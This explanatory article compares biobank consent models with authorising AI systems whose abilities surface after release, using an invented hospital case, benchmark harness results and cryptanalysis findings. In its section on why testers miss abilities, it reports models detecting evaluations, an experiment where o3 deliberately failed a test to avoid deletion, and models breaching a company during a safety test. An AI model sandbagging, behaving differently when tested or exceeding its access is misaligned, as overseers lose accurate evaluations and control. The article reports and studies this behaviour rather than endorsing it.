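# Authorising uses of AI systems whose capabilities are discovered after release

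## Permission given before the uses are known

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), authorisation is a decision by someone entitled to make it that people may use a system in a certain way. For example, a hospital may authorise a program for summarising letters, or a city council may authorise one for answering residents' questions. The decision usually comes before anyone knows everything the system can do, because people keep finding new abilities in AI models after their release. Medical research faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when researchers were asking people for blood and tissue to keep for studies that nobody had designed yet. Ethicists responded with several new kinds of consent.

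A frozen blood sample changes little after it is donated, but a laboratory with a new method can learn things from it that no one mentioned to the donor. Similarly, users can learn to do more with an AI model that hasn't changed since its release. In both cases, people can do more under the permission than they could when it was given, even though its wording is the same.

### What donors agreed to and what came later

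A biobank stores biological material such as blood or tissue, together with data about the donors, for future research. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) observe that when people donate, often no one involved, including the researchers, knows what the future uses will be. An ordinary clinical study recruits people for one stated purpose. In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out that a biobank, by contrast, may keep samples for years or decades and supply the same ones to dozens or hundreds of new projects a year, most of which researchers had not thought of when the donors were recruited.

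The Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up UK Biobank in 2003, for example, and from 2006 it recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69. By signing its *Consent Form* (2006), they gave permission for long-term storage and use of their blood and urine "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". UK Biobank stated in its *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) that it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" of the samples over the coming decades. The organisers planned for methods that did not exist yet. They kept reserve samples in liquid nitrogen at about -200°C so that laboratories could still measure very unstable substances many years later, and they preserved white blood cells so that laboratories could grow more genetic material from them.

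The most important of the later methods was whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA. Scientists sequenced the first human genome in 2003, after several years' work that cost almost $3 billion. UK Biobank's *Whole Genome Sequencing*, a notice to participants, explained that falling costs had made it possible to sequence all of them much sooner than anyone would have expected in 2006. The main phase cost £200 million for 450,000 people, or about £440 each. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.5 billion genetic variants. That is nearly 19 times as many as researchers had from the first method used on the samples, which reads selected points and estimates the rest. It is more than 40 times as many as they had from exome sequencing, which covers only the 2–3% of the genome that codes for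 proteins.

Researchers also found an unexpected use for proteins in the same stored blood. In April 2026, Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) that about a dozen companies had paid to measure some 3,000 proteins in samples from 50,000 participants. Researchers then found that they could use the proteins to identify people who would develop dementia ten years later. *UK Biobank partners with industry on 'most detailed' immune map* (pharmaphorum, 2026) describes a plan to continue the work by running detailed immune tests on 80,000 of the blood samples.

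Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, say that biobanks did not anticipate the sequencing of every sample, the partnerships that brought drug companies' money into publicly funded collections, or the steep rise in data sharing. Whether these were unforeseen is a matter of degree. UK Biobank's *Participant Information Leaflet* mentioned analysis "including genetic data", so donors knew that researchers would look at genes, although the consent form does not mention genes or sequencing. Once a method is familiar, a biobank can name it. Donors to the NIHR BioResource, another British collection, agree on its sample form that testing may include "the reading of my entire genetic code".

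Commercial use is more awkward. UK Biobank told donors in a 2009 leaflet that drug companies could apply to use the data like anyone else, and that no one would get "exclusive or preferential access". Ten years later, four companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) each put £25 million into the sequencing. In return they got nine months of exclusive access to the new sequences, linked to the rest of the data, before the general release. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *World's largest genetic project opens the door to new era for treatments* announced that release in November 2023. UK Biobank argued that without the companies' money there would have been no sequences to share. Other researchers lost nothing they already had, but a donor who had read the leaflet closely would not have expected the arrangement.

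More than 30,000 researchers in over 90 countries had registered to use UK Biobank by the time of that release. In April 2026, listings offering access to its data appeared on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Collins wrote in *A message to our participants* that the listings contained no personally identifying information, that Alibaba had removed them, and that UK Biobank understood there had been no sales. DW reported that UK Biobank suspended all access to its research platform while it put a limit on the size of files that researchers could take away. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that checking researchers before they get access is not enough and that oversight has to continue afterwards.

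### Training, release and access to a model

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model produces good outputs. Engineers do not program its abilities one at a time, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A late-discovered capability is something a model can do that neither its developer nor the body permitting its use knew about at release, when the developer first let other people use it. Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability, whether through better prompts, added tools, extra computing time or further training.

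Further training complicates the comparison with blood. *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, quotes the second International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, as saying that gains in ability increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. Some of that work refines the model for particular tasks, which changes the weights and, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Other techniques let the model use more computing power on a problem and can leave every weight unchanged. Only these techniques resemble a new test on an old sample. Refining the model gives whoever authorised it an obvious occasion to look again, since there is a new version to approve, but letting it use more computing power may not.

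How much control a company keeps after release also depends on who holds the weights. With hosted access, the company keeps them on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can restrict what customers do, change the model or switch it off. With open weights, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download, copy and run, and cannot recall the copies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

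A biobank is closer to hosted access, because researchers must apply to use UK Biobank, and it can refuse them or shut everyone out at once, as it did in April 2026. Collins told the Lords committee that researchers also may not export the weights of a model trained on participants' data from the platform, because a model can memorise its training data, so exporting the weights may also export the data.

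### Consent and authorisation

Three groups matter when someone permits the use of an AI system. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a school, uses it in its own work. The affected public are the people about whom or for whom the deployer uses it, and many of them will never use the system themselves or know its name.

Consent is a form of authorisation in which people permit what others do to them or to something of theirs. Barnes and colleagues give the usual test for valid consent, which is that it must be voluntary and based on an adequate understanding of the risks and benefits. A biobank needs other authorisations besides the donor's consent. A research ethics committee reviews the biobank's activities, and UK Biobank decides on each application to use the samples. An AI deployment often has authorisation without consent.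 The provider sets terms and the deployer decides what its staff may do within them, perhaps without anyone having asked the public. If the deployer's decision covers only a stated purpose, it is a purpose-bound permission.

Ethicists have distinguished six kinds of consent that bear on uses nobody has thought of yet, including specific, blanket and broad consent. Specific consent covers one described study or use, and researchers must ask the donor again for each new one. Blanket consent covers any future use. Broad consent covers a range of future uses within stated limits and under continuing review, usually by an ethics committee. UK Biobank's form, which covers "health-related research purposes", is an example of broad consent. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), who call blanket consent "general consent", found no common standard for separating it from broad consent.

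Under tiered consent, the donor says yes or no category by category. Someone might allow cancer research and nothing else, or allow universities but not companies. Dynamic consent lets a person review and change their consent over time, usually through a website where the biobank also reports what it is doing. Under meta-consent, which the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed, a person decides which kind of consent researchers must seek for which kind of use. In an example from Mikkelsen and colleagues, a donor wants researchers to ask every time about work that could have military applications, but gives a single broad consent to all publicly funded research on public health.

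The last two kinds, dynamic consent and meta-consent, overlap with the others. Wiertz and Boldt regard dynamic consent as a platform that a biobank can use to obtain specific or broad consent, and so not strictly as a kind of consent. Sheehan and colleagues class meta-consent as a version of dynamic consent because people can keep revising their choice.

### An invented hospital

The following case is invented. In January a hospital's information governance board, which decides what software staff may use on patient records, authorises a general-purpose model only for summarising letters between clinics, family doctors and patients. The hospital has hosted access to the model under a contract with the provider. It posts a notice in its waiting rooms saying that it uses software to summarise correspondence, but it does not ask patients for consent.

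In September, eight months on, a doctor asks the model an unplanned follow-up question about one letter and finds that it can flag likely early dementia from the wording. She and a colleague try the same question on sixty older letters, and the model flags nine patients. Four have since been diagnosed with dementia, two have been assessed and found not to have it, and three have never been assessed. Nine patients are far too few to show how often the model is right. The doctors also cannot tell whether it is responding to the patients' own sentences or to a suspicion that the family doctor had but did not spell out. The provider has not changed the model's weights, and it had never tested for this ability.

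The model can do more than the board knew when it authorised it, and the letters can now reveal something that nobody told the patients to expect. The letters are rather like UK Biobank's stored blood, because patients wrote or prompted them for a different reason. But UK Biobank gives researchers data without names, and it told donors that they would not get their results, apart from some measurements at the first visit. The hospital knows whose letters these are, and a flag could go into a patient's record and change her treatment.

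It is unclear who has to permit the new use. The board could widen its own decision, but it approved a tool for saving doctors' time and has no particular expertise in judging a test for dementia. The provider might object that it never offered the model as a dementia test, and a medical regulator might take an interest for the same reason. The patients have the most at stake, and some may have good reasons for not wanting to know the result.

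The hospital also has to choose what to allow before any of them decides. It could forbid the question altogether, let a small group go on testing it, or leave staff to their own judgement. Because the provider hosts the model, it could try to block such questions if the hospital asked. Had the hospital downloaded an open-weight model instead, the provider might never learn of the discovery, and the hospital would have to impose any restriction itself. The doctors' trial on sixty letters already went beyond the purpose that the board had authorised, though without it the board would have little evidence to consider. Whichever option the hospital chooses, the doctors now have the names of three people who may have early dementia, and need to know whether they may follow up these cases.

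## How a released model turns out to do more than was known

In the invented hospital, the doctors discovered something about a model that nobody had altered. The board could have been surprised in other ways. An engineer might have connected the model to the laboratory's test results so that it could compare them with the letters. A manager might have started using the summaries to decide which patients to see first. An audit might have shown that the summaries often leave out changes of dose. The board would need to respond differently in each case.

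### Four ways a permission can fall out of date

A model may have had an ability since its release without anyone testing for it, as with the dementia flags. In that case, the board gave its permission on incomplete information and needs to ask whether it would have made the same decision had it known. The system doesn't change when the ability is discovered, so nothing prompts a review. The model has the same ability at every other hospital that uses it, whether or not the staff know.

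In other cases people add an ability after release, by giving the model tools, training it further or letting it use more computing time. The board may have judged the original system correctly, but it now has to decide whether its permission covers the altered one. Someone makes each of these changes on a particular date, so the board can tell staff to ask first. It is less likely to hear about changes that the provider makes on its own computers and regards as routine improvements.

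People can also put a known ability to a new use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on the most capable models, gives the example of copywriting, which helps a company write internal messages and a propagandist write disinformation. The ability was already known, so further tests would not settle whether to allow the new use. A permission given for a specific purpose does not cover the new use, but a permission for the system as a whole may, even if the people who gave it never considered such a use.

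Finally, a use may prove more harmful than anyone thought. If the hospital's doctors stop reading the full letters and miss changes of dose, the board's permission still covers the use, but its reasons for giving that permission no longer hold. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out in *Deployment corrections* (2023) that such harms can take time to develop. One example they give is the loss of jobs in a critical industry, which may leave the industry more vulnerable.

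The dementia case involves both an untested ability and a new use of patients' letters. If the board considers only the new use, it may argue about purposes and never find out how often the flags are wrong. If it considers only the ability, it may overlook that the doctors' trial went beyond what the permission allowed.

It can be hard to tell an untested ability from an added one. An ability that appears only with the right prompt wording was in some sense there before anyone found the wording. In practice, an authorising body can treat an ability as untested if staff could have got the result with the approved set-up, and as added if they needed a new tool, further training or a much larger computing budget.

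### Getting more out of the same model

Anderljung and colleagues listed five techniques that people were already using in 2023 to unlock new abilities in released models. One is fine-tuning, which means training a model further for a particular task. For example, a model can be fine-tuned on a labelled collection of propaganda to make a propaganda detector.

The other techniques on the list can work without changing the model's weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user tells the model to work through a problem step by step. The model produces each part of its answer using what it has already written, so it can build on the intermediate steps. Users can also connect the model to tools such as a calculator or a search engine, which reliably do things the model does badly. They can have a language model write many versions of an instruction and keep the one that works best. Programmers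 can also use ready-made kits to build the model into a larger program. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, who can do more with better tools.

Developers have since built some of this into their products. OpenAI, for example, now trains its models to write out private reasoning before they answer, so users no longer have to ask for it. But much still depends on what The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls the harness. The harness is the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use, what it keeps from one request to the next, and how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

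Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, made up of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the model scored only 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics.

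OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long record instead of cutting it. The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

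OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and the 38.3% is not directly comparable with the 7.8%, which came from a different set of games. But OpenAI's own two figures come from the same model and the same games. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used the two settings, so ordinary customers had the stronger system. A board that relied on the official score would have underestimated the product its staff were using.

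In the dispute that followed, ARC Prize defended a standard harness because it makes comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* recounts. François Chollet, its co-founder, ruled out harnesses built specially for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. A common harness does help people compare models, but someone deciding whether to permit a system needs to know what it can do in the set-up staff will have, and preferably in the best one they could build.

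ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. In the standard harness the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapted harness preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
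| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better in the adapted harness with reasoning set to none than in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, and the best standard run cost about $26,000. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for the same model in the standard harness.

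These games may exaggerate the effect, because a player has to remember what happened over many moves. The same settings would probably make little difference on a task with one question and one answer. Extra computing doesn't always improve results as much either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the benchmark, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. An authorising body therefore can't tell how much ability is still hidden by looking at how much it would cost to reveal.

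A model that can run code can also make its own tools. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness with a sandbox, a closed-off space for writing and running programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. If a hospital authorised a model with three named tools, one of which ran code, it would in effect have authorised many more tools that the model could write itself.

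A provider can also expand what a system can do through a change it doesn't think of as adding an ability. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the hourly limit on customers' requests after a long period of safe use. Some customers have been running the model in a loop, so that it sets itself tasks and carries them out, but the old limit stopped these programs after a few minutes. The programs work under the new limit, and in the scenario a political group uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

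### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a higher-stakes case than puzzle games. In April 2026, the blog post *Claude Mythos* (3h4x, 2026) described access to the model as by invitation only, through a consortium called Project Glasswing. Its members were about 40 organisations doing defensive security work, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan. On 29 July, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) still called the model "unreleased". By then, Anthropic had let outsiders use it for more than three months, though the general public could not.

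When Anthropic launched the model, it knew the model could find and exploit weaknesses in almost any software, including several major encryption libraries. Those weaknesses were mistakes by programmers who had used sound algorithms incorrectly, and programmers can correct them. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the model could also find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. Such a flaw affects everyone who uses the algorithm, however carefully they have written their code.

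One of the algorithms was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Browsers use signature schemes to check that they are talking to the genuine website. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the model cut HAWK's key strength in half in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to about 2<sup>64</sup>.

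The model also improved attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

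The researchers had to prompt the model persistently to get these results. Willison (2026) quotes some of their prompts. In one, they complained that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so don't try, and wrote that "they need a good amount of prompting". In another they wrote, "no we don't want to change the targets". A tester who had asked once and accepted the first answer would probably have recorded that the model couldn't do it.

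They also had a suitable test. Schneier (2026) notes in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that Anthropic used CryptanalysisBench, a set of code-breaking problems whose creators had already seen models produce new results. These included an attack that recovers the secret key of an encryption scheme called SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. Anyone following this work could have suspected that a model as strong as Mythos might find something in HAWK, so a capability discovered late need not surprise specialists.

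For the organisations in Project Glasswing, whether the ability was untested or added depends on the terms of their access. If they could already run the model for 60 hours and spend $100,000, and Anthropic had not changed it since April, they had the ability from the start but had not tested it. If their budget was much smaller, someone would have had to add the ability by giving them more computing time. In either case, looking for flaws in a proposed signature scheme is plausibly defensive security work, so permission for such work would have covered the attack before anyone had considered it.

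### Why testers miss abilities before release

Anderljung and colleagues say that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after release. They call this the "unexpected capabilities problem". They recommend better testing, but consider it nearly impossible to test for everything a general-purpose model might do well, because the set of possible tasks is so large.

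Testers can only test a model on tasks they think of. A team that tries 1,000 tasks, each with ten prompts and ten combinations of tools, runs 100,000 tests and may still not have asked the model to look for signs of dementia in letters between clinics. Users as a group try far more things. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Users also find faults this way. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, one discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

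Some problems also arise only when a model is used outside the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues mention harmful interactions with other systems or organisations, and forms of misuse that only people with a motive would think of. Laboratory staff can simulate some of these, but they have to guess what those people would try.

Even when testers think of the right task, they may not bring out everything the model can do. If it fails, they know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and budget. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR still warned that its measurement of how well the model handled software tasks depended heavily on the evaluators' own choices. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

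Cost limits how thoroughly testers can examine a model. At the price of the HAWK attack, ten questions of similar difficulty would cost a million dollars, and most would probably turn up nothing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of new releases are making it harder for evaluators to keep up, and that dangerous models could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do. Testing can also do damage. According to Axios, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

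Models may also respond differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, defines evaluation awareness as the capability to tell testing from real use and adapt responses accordingly. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that they could separate test prompts from real ones. The model's activity therefore contained the information it would need to behave differently in a test.

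More recent models often mention outright that they might be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation mainly checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it can do, so the 96% figure is more relevant to hidden bad behaviour than to hidden abilities.

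A model may also consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audits of the same model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal signals connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

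Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would matter more for undiscovered abilities. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test and a hidden note stating that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Testers do not normally threaten a model with deletion, so the experiment does not measure how often sandbagging happens in ordinary tests. But it does show that a low score can be misleading even when the prompts, tools and budget are adequate.

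### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Anderljung and colleagues report that as developers add computing power and data, a model's overall performance, measured by its error rate on its training task, has tended to improve smoothly, while particular abilities have improved much more abruptly. Their examples are a type of arithmetic that works with remainders, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. If they are right, testers may find it harder to foresee a dangerous ability in the next model and warn the people who authorise its use.

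Sceptics argue that the jump in ability may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. That rises to about 35% when its accuracy on each digit reaches 90%, and to about 82% when it reaches 98%. Researchers who count correct digits would see steady progress, while those who count only complete answers would see a model that could hardly do the task become good at it.

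The sceptics' argument gives testers a reason to use finer measures, which may give earlier warning. But a partly correct answer is often useless. For example, gradual progress towards forging a bank's signature does no visible harm until an attacker succeeds, so the people affected would experience a sudden change even if the underlying skill had grown smoothly. Testers also can't apply finer measures to tasks that nobody has thought of testing.

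ARC Prize's records support both sides to some extent. On the first version of its benchmark, scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. o3 then reached 75.7%, though OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public practice problems. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 reached 99.9% in September.

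Part of the last jump comes from the change of harness. But GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% in the standard harness, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's official score from less than two months before, so that change is unlikely to explain the whole jump. The games may also make progress look abrupt. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Its score on a game therefore tends to be very low or very high, and a modest improvement in working out rules could raise the total score a lot.

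This dispute is mostly about what changes from one model to the next. When a model's weights stay the same after release, an untested ability doesn't grow, and its discovery depends on when somebody tries something that reveals it. A finer measure would not have shown the hospital's board a gradual rise in the model's ability to flag dementia between January and September.

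## Broad consent and whether it can be informed

In January, the hospital's board could not have asked patients about dementia flags, because nobody knew that the model could produce them. Biobanks have the same difficulty when they recruit donors, so many ask for broad consent. Critics object that consent is not informed if people do not know what they are agreeing to.

### Why biobanks stopped asking about each study

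Specific consent was the norm in research on people until the debate about biobanks began in the 1990s. It suits studies where the main danger is physical. Mikkelsen and colleagues give the example of a treadmill exercise experiment that includes a muscle biopsy. Before volunteers sign, researchers can tell them most of what could go wrong, such as injuries from exertion and pain or infection from the biopsy.

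A large biobank could hardly ask participants to consent to each study separately. If UK Biobank supplied 100 studies a year and asked each of its half a million participants about every one, it would send out 50 million requests a year, or about two a week to each person. Many people would not reply, and if those who did were healthier or better educated than the rest, this would bias the results. Mikkelsen and colleagues also expect some participants to tire of the requests and start agreeing without much thought. The biobank would probably have to stop talking to donors in person, although there is some evidence that people understand more that way. Some donors will also have died or become unable to decide. A biobank for dementia research would constantly have donors who could no longer decide, because dementia takes away people's capacity to consent.

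These reasons show that specific consent would be burdensome and might mean little after enough requests, but not that broad consent is valid. A surgeon can't skip consent for a planned operation just because asking would take too long.

### The objection and the delegation reply

The main objection to broad consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent is valid only if it is informed.
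2. People are informed only if they know how others will use what they give.
3. When donors join a biobank, nobody knows many of the later uses.
4. Therefore, the donors' consent to those uses is invalid.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first premise. The third is a fact about biobanks, which UK Biobank admitted in its own leaflet. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and there are two reasons to take it seriously. The risks may depend on the particular study, and people also care about what they help to bring about. In *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, Wiertz and Boldt (2022) point out that self-determination includes deciding which research purposes to support. A donor who opposes military research, for example, has a reason to object to her donation being used for it, even if the research could never harm her.

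Sheehan and colleagues reject the second premise and call the mistake behind it the "fallacy of specific consent". They argue that people routinely make valid choices that leave later choices to someone else. One example is asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant. You do not know what you will eat, but you know enough to decide whether to let your friend choose. They also mention marriage, in which two people commit to a future neither can predict.

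On this view, what people need to know depends on the decision they are making. To choose a dish, you need to know what is in it, but to let a friend choose for you, you need to know roughly how she will decide and what she will take into account. Similarly, a donor who lets a biobank choose studies doesn't need a list of them, but she does need to know how the biobank will choose, which values will guide it and what it hopes to achieve. If the biobank has told her nothing about how it decides, the critics are right that her consent is uninformed.

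The delegation reply defeats the objection as it stands, but it supports real biobanks only to the extent that they resemble the friend in the restaurant. The friend knows your tastes, you will see the dish within half an hour, and you can send it back. A biobank's committee has never met the donor, and it makes decisions for decades that she may never hear about. Marriage is also a long and serious commitment, but a husband and wife can argue about each decision as it comes up. A biobank therefore has to make up for these missing safeguards by setting limits in advance and reporting what it has done. Delegation also requires someone to do the choosing. Under blanket consent nobody has that job, so the reply does little to support it.

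### Agreeing to a system of governance

The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, takes a similar view in its Declaration of Taipei, adopted in 2002 and revised in 2016. Under the declaration, researchers who collect samples for one project need specific consent. If a biobank collects them for "multiple and indefinite uses", consent is valid only if the biobank has adequately informed donors about how it works.

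The things donors must know, according to the WMA, include the biobank's purpose, the risks, who can get access, how the biobank protects privacy, and whether donors will hear about findings that concern them. Where applicable, they must also know about commercial use and transfers to other institutions or countries. If the biobank makes samples impossible to trace to a person, it must warn donors that they may not be able to find out what happens to their samples and will no longer be able to withdraw them. Donors must also know the governance arrangements, including how long the biobank will keep material, what will happen if it closes or changes owner, who is responsible for it, and how it handles complaints.

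A biobank can provide all of this without predicting specific studies. An independent ethics committee then has to approve the use of the material and check whether the original consent is sufficient for the planned research. If it is not, donors may need some other protection. *Consent* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on health research, describes this form of broad consent as "really an agreement that others will govern the research".

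If donors consent to a system of governance, a departure from its rules is a bigger change for them than a new research method. Whole-genome sequencing gave UK Biobank a new method for the kind of research donors had signed up for. The drug companies' exclusive access to the sequences involved no new science, but it departed from the rules in the leaflet.

The Declaration may soon change. The WMA told its council that it had begun revising it in April 2025, partly because AI and the growing ability to link data are breaking down the distinctions between care, research and public health (WMA, 2026). The revision was still under discussion in September, when experts met in Oslo to consider the tension between consent, the common good and trust in public authorities (WMA, *The Fourth Open Expert Meeting*, 2026).

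Donors may not take in a list as long as the WMA's. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* reports on a survey of patients who had joined a biobank at a Canadian teaching hospital. 78% felt that the consent discussion had given them enough understanding, and the other 22% were neutral. When the researchers asked what they remembered of it, the answers were less reassuring:

| What patients recalled from the discussion | Share of patients |
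|---|---|
| They would donate biological material | 87% |
| Genetic research might use their samples | 66% |
| The study would use health information related to their disease | 64% |
| Other hospitals or universities might use their samples | 48% |
| For-profit drug companies might use their samples | 20% |
| They did not recall the discussion | 10% |

The patients may have understood what they signed and forgotten it later, so these figures do not prove that they were uninformed at the time. But they remembered what they had given much better than who might use it. According to the delegation reply, donors can consent without knowing the studies only because they know about the people and rules behind them, but these patients tended to forget about those people and rules.

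### Information, values and duration

Mikkelsen and colleagues think a biobank shouldn't be judged by how closely it imitates an ordinary clinical study. Once a donor has given blood, she faces little further physical risk. The main danger is that information about her will get out through a hack, a leak or a careless recipient. Wiertz and Boldt note that this information could harm her if it reached an insurer or an employer. The risk depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares data, and much less on whether a particular study is about asthma or arthritis. Researchers may also use donors' samples in ways that go against the donors' values.

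Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore propose three criteria for consent to a biobank:

- **Information:** potential donors learn about the relevant risks and benefits, especially the risks to their personal information.
- **Value:** donors can assess whether the research fits their own values, and can give or refuse consent on that basis.
- **Duration:** donors have ethical protection for as long as they take part, with a real opportunity to think again and withdraw.

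Broad consent can inform donors well, because the biobank's security and access rules already exist at enrolment and staff can explain them then. Since the biobank asks for consent only once, it can also spend more time with each donor. Specific consent may inform donors less well, because a form about one study draws their attention to that study, when most of the risk lies in how the biobank is run.

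Mikkelsen and colleagues find broad consent inadequate on the other two criteria. A scope such as "health-related research" gives donors' values only shallow protection, since it leaves unclear whether some future studies are covered. Broad consent fails on duration because biobanks that use it often have little further contact with donors. People forget that they joined, so their right to withdraw is of little use to them.

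Wiertz and Boldt object that this defence of broad consent reduces self-determination to avoiding harm. That is a fair criticism of how Mikkelsen and colleagues apply the information criterion, because they count only risks there. But their value criterion does cover the donor's interest in what she supports. Wiertz and Boldt also deny that leaks are the only risk. Citing the bioethicist Thomas Ploug, they warn that patients who worry about how others will use their data may lose trust in their doctors and withhold information from them, which would worsen their treatment.

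Mikkelsen and colleagues would keep broad consent but make it "deep" by adding two requirements. One is that reviewers decide whether each new study falls within the scope of the consent, separately from whether it is safe, useful or otherwise ethical. The consent form would have to state the biobank's core values and any kinds of research it rules out, so that reviewers have a basis for this decision. The reviewers would also have to watch for studies that most donors would accept but a minority would find objectionable.

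The other requirement is continuing information. Regularly, perhaps once a year, the biobank would tell all living donors who are still able to decide what it has found, what it has newly approved and what it plans to do. Many biobanks already send out newsletters. Mikkelsen and colleagues would also write this duty into the consent form, so that the consent would be valid only if the biobank fulfilled it. Donors might get tired of the updates too, but they could ignore them without having to make a decision.

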